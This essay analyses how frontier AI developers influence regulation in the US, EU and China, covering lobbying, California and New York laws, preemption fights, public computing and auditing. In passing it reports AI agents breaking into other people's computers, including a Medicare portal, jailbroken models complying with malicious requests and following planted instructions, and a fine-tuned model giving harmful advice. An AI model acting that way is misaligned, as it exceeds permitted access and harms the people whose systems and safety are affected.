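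DeepSeek's experience with Huawei's chips is more direct evidence of the limits of state control. In 2025 officials reportedly encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek's engineers ran into persistent technical problems, even with help from a Huawei team, and returned to Nvidia's chips for training. Officials could influence which chips DeepSeek tried, but they needed engineers at both companies to make the training work.

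China's government depends less on private investors than the American government does. It controls the largest banks and the electricity grid, and local officials can provide land quickly, so it has more ways to pay for data centres when private companies hesitate. If Liang was right about chips, however, money has not been the main shortage, and loans from state banks do not give developers the skill to use inferior chips.

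China's government probably still needs developers' help, though on terms that its political control has changed. Chinese developers can rarely refuse in public, so any bargaining happens in private, where outsiders see little of it. Officials might also rely on private developers for convenience, and could perhaps replace them if they had to. They have been willing to make developers' work harder for the sake of another aim. In 2025, partly to give Chinese chipmakers more customers, they discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips, which Washington had just agreed to let Nvidia sell to China again.

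## Who shapes the rules on frontier AI

The American government could take two of Anthropic's models off the market with a letter, but most rules for frontier AI take longer to make, which gives developers time to influence them. California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and the White House have all made or tried to make such rules since 2024. Stating the theories' predictions before examining these efforts makes for a fairer test.

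Pluralists would expect rules to follow public demand. They would expect different groups to win on different issues, and the industry to lose often, especially when many voters care about the outcome. A long run of industry victories against clear majorities would count against pluralism.

Capture theorists expect regulation to serve established firms. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 version, those firms want strict regulation because it keeps competitors out. Later versions also count rules that are too weak or that officials do not enforce as capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is most likely where technology changes quickly, firms know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, as in AI.

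Together, these versions of the capture theory can explain almost any law, since a strict law keeps out newcomers and a lenient one spares incumbents. Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture more narrowly in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), where a policy must both harm the public interest and result from industry influence. Under this definition, a law that the industry opposed and could not change would count against the theory.

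Stone's argument implies that governments will negotiate with developers over laws that depend on the developers' skilled work. It also implies that measures developers are ready to carry out will displace harder ones, partly because officials stop proposing measures that seem unlikely to succeed. A demanding requirement that worked despite developers' resistance would be evidence against regime theory.

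Capture theory and regime theory both predict mild laws, so a mild law is not evidence for one over the other. Provisions that regulators can enforce without developers' help are more informative. A regulator can collect a fine from an uncooperative company, so under regime theory, legislators have little reason to weaken fines. If they weaken fines along with testing duties, capture or fear of losing investment is a better explanation.

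### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to undergo third-party audits, created a state division to oversee the largest models, and protected whistleblowers, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Operators of computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were and be able to shut down the training of an advanced model.

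Google wrote that Wiener's bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup (2024). Meta and more than 130 startup founders also objected. A coalition letter from the trade association SIIA (2024) called some requirements impractical or even technically infeasible. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener it supported federal regulation but opposed his bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that seven leading companies, including Anthropic, were lobbying against the bill or belonged to trade groups that were, though members do not always share their group's views.

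Legislators dropped the new division and the criminal penalties from SB 1047 in August. Anthropic had asked for several of the changes. The Decoder reported that the company then told Governor Newsom the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI remained opposed. Engadget's *Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the Assembly passed the bill 41 to 9. Newsom vetoed it a month later.

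When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security" (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He then asked a group of researchers to propose guardrails for a later law. The group's leader, Fei-Fei Li, ran an AI startup and had vocally opposed the bill (Fortune, 2024).

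The group's report favoured disclosure and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener's next bill, S.B. 53, followed it closely. The bill requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. By the time it passed, it required neither audits nor the ability to shut a model down. For models that developers use only internally, late amendments also replaced public risk assessments with confidential summaries sent to the state. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was running on a model used only internally.

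Anthropic supported S.B. 53, as did unions, civil society groups and AI safety organisations. According to another California Assembly analysis, two trade groups opposed it and three more would accept it only with further changes, though some groups may not have had time to react to the latest amendments. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026.

Newsom's stated objection to the first bill was that it covered only very large models, regardless of how people used them. S.B. 53 also does this, so the objection does not explain why he signed it. The main difference between the bills was how much they required. The expert report may also have influenced his decision, as may a failed attempt in Congress that summer to stop states from regulating AI at all.

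### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger than the version that will take effect in January. The earlier version would have required developers to ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Its maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

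Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill that December. The changes removed the duty to avoid unreasonable risk, cut the maximum fines by 90%, and brought most of the remaining duties close to California's. But New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days.

While Hochul was still deciding, Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, released an advertisement against the bill's sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. The group claimed that his bill would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. The timing suggests that this pressure may have influenced Hochul, but she also had a more ordinary reason to amend the bill, since companies were asking for consistent rules across states and California already had a law she could copy.

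Illinois's S.B. 315, which takes effect on the same day as New York's law, does require independent audits. Newsom's veto therefore had not stopped other states from considering audits, and a later state could require more than the first two.

### The European code and the delay

The EU's AI Act states the duties of general-purpose model developers in broad terms, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts led the drafting of the code, and nearly a thousand people and organisations took part. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts.

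*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a claim that successive drafts diluted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI until protections for human rights became optional. The paper does not trace which company asked for which change, so it is better evidence of how the code changed than of why. Under the final text of July 2025, developers of the riskiest models are still expected to use independent outside evaluators in many cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

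The EU then postponed a different part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, which were due to start in August 2026. A law that came into force in July moved most of these duties to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Airbus, Mistral and dozens of other European companies had asked for a two-year pause. Birhane and colleagues object that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to simplify the Act. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, which would have been a problem even without lobbying.

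Frontier developers gained less from the delay than companies that use AI in hiring or build it into products. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in place, and the Commission's power to enforce them took effect on schedule. The law that postponed the high-risk duties also banned using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent, after months of public anger over Grok.

### The campaign to override state laws

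Much of the AI industry and the Trump administration have repeatedly tried to get Congress to override state AI laws with a national rule, which is known as preemption. Anthropic was an exception in June 2025, when Dario Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The next month the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once he had lost. But Transformer's *A deal not worth making* notes that supporters could not find even 50 votes. A second attempt to attach preemption to an unrelated bill failed, and PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* describes plans for a third, in a package on children's online safety.

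In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to legislate that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that several parts of the order had stalled by May.

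The pressure may still have had some effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original and before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC as complaining that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But Colorado's governor had doubted the original law since he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have hastened its replacement. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, also in May, even though the trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

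In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed freezing state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and audits every six months by licensed auditors with full access to their records, staff and systems. The draft would also have given CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

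The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, was narrower. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill to override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

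Congress had passed neither version by early December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, was still asking for one standard in all 50 states, while EPIC's director wanted a national law as strong as the best state ones. Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the number they need to end debate on most bills, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Opponents of preemption have so far shown that they can defend state laws, which is easier than passing a federal one.

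### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 met no such resistance, because it contained only commitments they had accepted. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for oversight. The accord creates no legal duties, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

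The companies also kept control of the details. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, and that the companies will meet among themselves to set standards. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had admitted outside evaluators, but the companies had chosen the evaluators and negotiated their terms.

### Which cases separate the theories

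The table gives a judgement of how well each outcome fits.

| Outcome | Best fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| S.B. 53 replaced S.B. 1047 | All three | A broad coalition passed a law over trade groups' objections, but it mostly required what leading developers already did |
| New York cut its fines | Capture, or fear of losing investment | Collecting a fine takes no help from the developer |
| Illinois required audits | Pluralism, slightly | A duty that failed in one state passed in another |
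| The EU code became milder | Regime theory and capture | The drafters needed developers' knowledge, and developers wanted fewer duties |
| The EU delayed high-risk duties | All three | Many businesses wanted it, and the standards were not ready |
| Preemption failed in Congress | Pluralism | A mixed coalition of states, parents' groups and both parties beat the president and much of the industry |
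| The White House accord | Regime theory and capture | The companies wrote down what they were willing to do |

Federal preemption of state AI laws is the clearest case. Much of the industry campaigned for it with the president's support and lost. Regime theory does little to explain this result, because a state law stays in force without any new cooperation between Congress and the developers.

None of the American laws fits Stigler's version of capture well. Their heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a new competitor is exempt for years. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought regulatory barriers mattered little in an industry with "billion-dollar training runs", because the cost of computing already keeps newcomers out.

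Regime theory's strongest prediction is that a demanding law will achieve less than hoped if developers do only what it clearly requires. No case tests this yet, because California's law requires too little and Illinois's audits have not begun.

### What researchers have measured

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American civil society groups and four with people at European ones. They did not invite anyone who worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models.

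In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, where companies affect which problems and solutions officials consider, as an important channel of influence. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, the selective release of information in 9, and donations in only 4. Most experts worried more about weak regulation than about rules that shut out competitors, and most did not think American AI policy was already captured.

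These numbers show which channels experts noticed but not how much any channel changed a law, and the United States had hardly any laws on frontier AI to change in early 2024. The answer about donations is probably out of date. The finding on agenda-setting is still useful because Stone's theory also implies that influence often comes before anyone drafts a bill. An interviewee who had worked in Congress said companies like to argue in "the . . . technical weeds", where officials are at a disadvantage.

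Birhane and colleagues reviewed 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, which they had sorted into 27 types. The most common argument in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation. They say they did not measure how much capture occurs. Their list includes breaking existing laws and running advertisements, which can happen whether or not a regulator gives way.

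Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested the narrower claim that companies overwhelm agencies with technical material that nobody else can match. They examined 2,664 comments that organisations and individuals submitted to American federal agencies on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law.

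This is good evidence against one form of capture, at least in public comments. It fits the earlier interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload. But a company that can talk to officials in private has less need to fill a public comment with footnotes. Tran and colleagues also measured what people sent to agencies but did not check how the agencies responded. They cite other research that found businesses influenced final rules more than other commenters did.

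### Money and votes

Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a record for the company. Nvidia uses a different accounting method, so the comparison is rough. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter.

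Lobbying totals are a poor measure of opposition to safety rules. Anthropic's filing covered export controls, children's safety and electricity bills, and companies also lobby for government help. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports comments by Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, who gave about equal weight to companies' efforts to oppose safety rules and to get government help.

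The companies and their investors put far more into the November elections. Leading the Future, which favours light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which supports stricter rules, spent more than $63 million. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's main arm had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

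Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, while Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* explains that Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate does not mean that its money worked better. In the New York primary in June, the race that mattered most to both groups, Public First spent $15 million for Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Bores lost. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent $4.1 million on a Republican senator who lost a seat her party normally wins easily. It also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds in Florida, who later came out in favour of state AI rules.

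Public opinion was much more one-sided than the spending. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In NBC's exit poll at the election, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Neither question covered audits or incident reports, so legislators can satisfy this opinion in many ways, including with weak rules.

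Candidates who attacked the AI industry did well in November. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes winners in Texas, Ohio and Wisconsin who campaigned on voters' unease about data centres. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes. Democrats would probably have gained many of these seats without mentioning AI.

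The election gives some support to the pluralist view, since rich donors paid for rival campaigns and several of the biggest spenders lost. A critic would answer that both AI networks relied largely on technology money. People who want AI development to stop altogether had no comparable sponsor.

### Quiet and noisy politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper argued that business usually prevails on subjects most voters ignore. Managers know the technical details, politicians and journalists defer to them, and expert committees often make the important decisions. If many voters start following a subject, politicians have a reason to learn about it and to defy business. He contrasted rules on corporate takeovers, which few people follow, with executive pay, which angers many.

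The failure of preemption fits this account well, since the proposal became widely known and alarmed parents and state officials of both parties. New York's fines fit too, because they were reduced during negotiations that few voters could have noticed, months after the legislature's public vote. A fine is easy to understand, so the developers' technical knowledge does not explain the cut well.

S.B. 1047 is harder for Culpepper to explain. It was probably the most publicised state AI bill of its year, and actors and famous scientists supported it, but the industry still got its veto. He would reply that the attention came from people who already followed AI, and that most Californians had no view. Newsom had little to fear from the wider public in 2024. A governor who vetoed a similar bill in 2027 would take a larger political risk.

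However, voters may not notice the parts of a law that determine whether it works. In 2026 they cared about data centres, electricity bills and jobs. Few will follow a dispute about which records an auditor may read, or whether an evaluator gets access to a version of the model without safeguards. Public pressure can therefore make a law more likely to pass while leaving developers with most of their influence over its details. To resist developers on these details, officials need experts more than publicity.

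### Why a developer's support proves little

OpenAI opposed S.B. 1047, then expressed support for New York's law when Hochul signed the milder version. Meanwhile, its president, Brockman, was one of the largest donors to the group trying to keep the law's author out of Congress. He gave as an individual, so this does not strictly contradict OpenAI's statement, but the statement alone would give a misleading picture.

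A company may support a law because it sincerely prefers it. It may have shaped the law to suit itself, which could amount to capture. Or it may expect some law to pass and have decided to make the best of it. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson called this last response strategic accommodation in a 2002 article on the New Deal. They argued that scholars had mistaken employers' adjustment to social insurance for evidence that employers had wanted it.

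Timing helps to distinguish these explanations. A company that sincerely supports a law is likely to speak up while the law can still fail, whereas one that is only accommodating it is likely to change sides if a real chance of defeating it appears. The changes a company requests from legislators are also evidence, especially if it requests them in private. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that favour AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

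Anthropic supported S.B. 53 before the legislature voted, which is evidence that it was not merely accommodating the law. But Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law would require little change from it and would bind less careful competitors. The former congressional staff member quoted earlier described this motive: a large company writes its existing practices into law and forces its competitors "to be operating at that level". The result could still benefit the public, in which case it would not be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition.

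The roughly $40 million Anthropic gave to Public First is stronger evidence that it wanted more regulation than it faced, because the money helped elect legislators who had written strict state laws, and Anthropic could not control them afterwards. It might also expect those legislators to listen to it. The record does not rule out that it had both motives.

### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing independent evaluators inside each company, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

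There is good reason to read the essay as sincere. It followed a summer in which several companies' models broke into other people's computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training at their own expense. Amodei had also warned about the dangers of AI for years before any regulator threatened him.

A capture theorist would note that the leading companies gain if they agree to slow down together, because none loses its place and each saves some of the enormous cost of racing. Competition law normally forbids such agreements between rivals. OpenAI's lobbying that quarter included antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to Infobae. Such protection could help companies warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models, but it could also shelter a cartel. The effect would depend on what the exemption covered and whether an outside body could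 see the agreements.

Accommodation is also plausible, because companies that expected stricter rules had a reason to propose their own. The European Commission had just gained its enforcement powers, the Federal Trade Commission was demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and an election was two months away.

The executives' statements fit all of these explanations, so their later choices are better evidence. If a company supported a binding limit that an outside authority could enforce even against the company's own judgement, and did so while the limit could still be defeated, its support would be hard to explain as accommodation. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have carried out only the first of Amodei's proposals, the embedded evaluators.

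Calls from employees are somewhat easier to interpret, because employees can lose a great deal by speaking out. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September before his shares had vested and warned that AI could kill everyone. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he believed the warning, though not that he was right. Employees who stay usually own shares and may gain from a slowdown that protects their company's lead.

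Employees can also change what a company's leaders do. After Bores lost his primary, many OpenAI staff objected to Brockman's donations, and he withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future. Developers compete hard for a small number of researchers and cannot easily replace those who leave. Regulators also have reason to protect these employees from retaliation, since they may be the only people who can report that a company has quietly resumed training it promised to pause.

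## Whether the state can replace what it depends on

Officials would rely less on whistleblowers and cooperative developers if they had their own computers, experts and models. Dependence, as Emerson defines it, falls when the same thing becomes available elsewhere at a bearable cost. But a government that pays to fix one shortage may still lack something else, or may replace one powerful supplier with another.

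### Public computers

In January 2023 a US federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing power and data. Congress did not provide the money. A year later the National Science Foundation started a pilot that relied heavily on gifts, including about $30 million in computing and support from Nvidia, $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft, and contributions from OpenAI and Anthropic. An academic trying to study these companies independently could therefore be using resources they had donated.

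Governments have since planned much larger machines, though private ones remain far ahead.

| Machine or programme | Size | Stage | Chip designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 chips | Running | Nvidia |
| British expansion | About 109,000 chips, if it means twenty Isambards | Due by 2030 | AMD, Intel and Nvidia are partners |
| Solstice, United States | 100,000 newer chips, worth roughly 250,000 H100s | Announced in October 2025 | Nvidia |
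| One EU "gigafactory" | Over 100,000 chips | Bidding | Letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm |
| OpenAI, for comparison | 1.74 million H100 equivalents | In use in December 2025 | Mainly Nvidia |

The British chip count comes from the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The gigafactory figure comes from a German ministry, as reported in Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026).

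Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, had the same number of chips in April 2026 as at its launch in July 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At the pace Epoch AI has measured, the largest private data centre would have more than doubled in those nine months. DSIT (2026), the British technology ministry, puts planned spending on public computing at over £2 billion, about as much as Amazon invests in four days. If the planned expansion succeeds, Britain will have roughly as many chips in 2030 as SpaceXAI had in one data centre in September 2024, although newer chips would be more powerful.

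The European Commission opened bidding in July 2026 for up to seven AI gigafactories. *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* (The Brussels Times) puts the budget at up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, counted only about €1 billion as committed. *Gigafactory AI, più che le città si candidano le partecipate di Stato* (Key4biz) puts a large site at over 120 megawatts. Seven 120-megawatt sites would together have less power than the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle.

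The Commission had received no AI gigafactory bids by October, three weeks before the deadline, and postponed it, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Large consortia often bid at the last moment, so this is weak evidence of a lack of interest. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* names several groups preparing bids, but reports that Deutsche Telekom was wary of the economics.

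The winning consortia will run the gigafactories, and public bodies will buy computing time from them. Europe would then rely less on Amazon and Microsoft for computing, but about as much as before on American chip designers. A supplier can't easily take back a machine it has sold, so this dependence matters most when a government wants to expand or replace its machines. The US government could also use export controls to delay an order.

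How much public computing a regulator needs depends on whether it wants to train models or test them. Running all of Isambard-AI at full speed, it would take about seven months to perform the 10^26 operations California uses as its threshold for a frontier model. Swiss public universities used roughly a fifteenth as many operations to train the model Apertus on a national supercomputer in 2025. Testing takes far less computing. The largest awards in a recent British round of computing allocations were 150,000 chip-hours over six months, enough to run 34 chips continuously. Researchers can run many tests with that if they have a model's weights, but more chips would not give them access to the weights of a closed model.

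### Public experts

The UK AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. It has advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. Its American counterpart, CAISI, began with much less. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Most federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000, while OpenAI's stock awards reportedly averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025.

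Governments can still attract some good people despite the pay. The British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, as its chief technology officer. They may have valued the public purpose of the work, or the unusual chance to examine several companies' models. Keeping experts is harder. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic, and Collin Burns left the same post after four days in 2026.

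Movement between developers and institutes brings officials knowledge they could hardly get otherwise. It also gives officials who hope to work for a developer a reason not to offend it.

Both institutes have made useful discoveries without a developer's help. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of several DeepSeek models, whose weights anyone could download. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them.

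CAISI needed no permission from DeepSeek to test its open models, but American developers decide whether CAISI can examine their closed ones. CAISI can therefore be most independent when it studies foreign companies' open models, which could give the public a lopsided picture even if every test is sound.

In 2025, the British institute's researchers and their university colleagues studied political persuasion using both open and closed models. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people, they found that extra training and well-chosen instructions generally increased a model's persuasiveness more than greater size did. The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Regulators can learn a lot about AI in general from such studies, but they would not have learned from them that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare portal.

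### Models with published weights

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones in general capability by about four months in 2026. The British institute's estimate in December 2025 was four to eight months. If a closed model released in January were the first that could guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, a four-month lag means an open model might be able to do the same in May. A regulator that could study only open models would then discover the danger four months after the public began using the closed model.

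The estimates also start at a model's release. If the developer had already used the model internally for three months, the regulator would be seven months behind. The three months of internal use matter because some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models.

Regulators can nevertheless learn what to look for by studying open models. Hadfield describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a publicly available model on examples of insecure code. The model then gave bad advice on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting that someone unhappy with their spouse hire a hitman. A regulator who knows about this effect can ask developers whether they check for it.

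The regulator still cannot assume that a closed model behaves like an open one. Two models with equal test scores may have been trained differently, and developers usually surround a closed model with classifiers and monitors that an open model lacks. Hadfield adds that understanding how models behave with real users requires data from millions of conversations, which only the company running the model has. Someone who tests a closed model over the internet may also be unable to tell whether the company later changed it.

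Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish many of the strongest open models, and they could stop publishing them. Nobody can recall copies already downloaded, but within a year or so regulators would learn little about the frontier from them. Some open models may also depend on closed ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using answers from its closed model, Claude, on a large scale to train their own models.

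### Licensed private regulators

Governments could leave more of the technical work to private specialists. Together with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", which would work as follows:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. For example, a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than existing methods already do.
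2. It licenses several private regulators to compete for developers' business. Each one devises its own tests and technical requirements for achieving the outcomes.
3. Every developer must hire one of these regulators and meet its requirements. A developer in good standing with its private regulator is also in good standing with the government.
4. The government checks whether the private regulators are achieving the outcomes, and suspends or withdraws the licences of those that fail.

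Private regulators could pay more than the civil service and raise money to invent better tests. Competition among them would make it easier for a government to close down a bad one, because its clients could move to another. American stockbrokers already answer to a private body, FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises, but FINRA has no competitor.

This replaces much of the expertise the state lacks, though Hadfield acknowledges that the system "rests entirely on the capacity of government to regulate" the private regulators. She thinks regulating them is easier than regulating developers directly, because officials can judge results without knowing the best way to achieve them. Officials can also require the release of data as a condition of the licence.

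Her argument works well for self-driving cars, since officials can count accidents, but less well for rare catastrophes. A year without an AI-assisted biological attack gives officials almost no evidence about whether a private regulator's tests are good. They would have to judge the tests themselves, which takes the same kind of expertise they were trying to do without.

The private regulators would also depend on developers for their income. Hadfield replies that a lenient regulator risks losing all its clients at once if the government withdraws its licence. But this threat works only if officials notice the leniency, and each regulator would have very few frontier AI clients. A regulator with two equally valuable clients would lose half its income immediately if one left for a more lenient competitor, while the government might take years to reward it for having been strict.

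In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed a voluntary system in which developers that met a private body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by users who misused their models. This protection would give developers a reason to accept checks that they were not required to accept, but some injured people would lose the right to sue.

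### California's two auditing laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws that prepare for independent checking but do not require it. S.B. 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire one. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill, but the law omits the protection from lawsuits that he proposed. A court may consider an audit as evidence without treating it as conclusive.

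A.B. 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state estimated that an earlier version would cost $5–10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

Legislators weakened both bills before passing them. The July version of S.B. 813 would have set up a commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise for so many industries. The final law replaces the commission with working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An earlier version of A.B. 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final version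 only bars them from seeking one during the audit.

California has tried several times to require AI audits, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists bills that lost the requirement. It also quotes a letter from trade groups that called the existing AI auditing system "virtually non-existent". Legislators are reluctant to require audits when there are few auditors, and without a requirement, investors are reluctant to fund new auditing firms. The Illinois audit duty will create some customers for these firms in 2027, which policy analyst Justine Gluck expects to be "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026).

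S.B. 813 lets an auditor accept market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out the most direct form of financial pressure, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to favor the company.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and three colleagues published in 2013, suggests how much auditors' independence can matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their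 pollution.

A state could similarly charge developers a fee and choose the auditors itself. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. But the Gujarat researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to know whether central payment would be enough without the repeated measurements. Repeating an AI audit takes skilled testers and access to the model, so the state would need at least a small team of its own.

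### Taking over a developer

A home state could try to end its dependence on a developer by seizing the company. In the United States this would probably require a new law. The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business and collect information about an industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers to report very large training runs. But Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

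Congress could grant that authority, as it did before Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in 1917. The Constitution would still require fair compensation, which could approach a trillion dollars for Anthropic alone.

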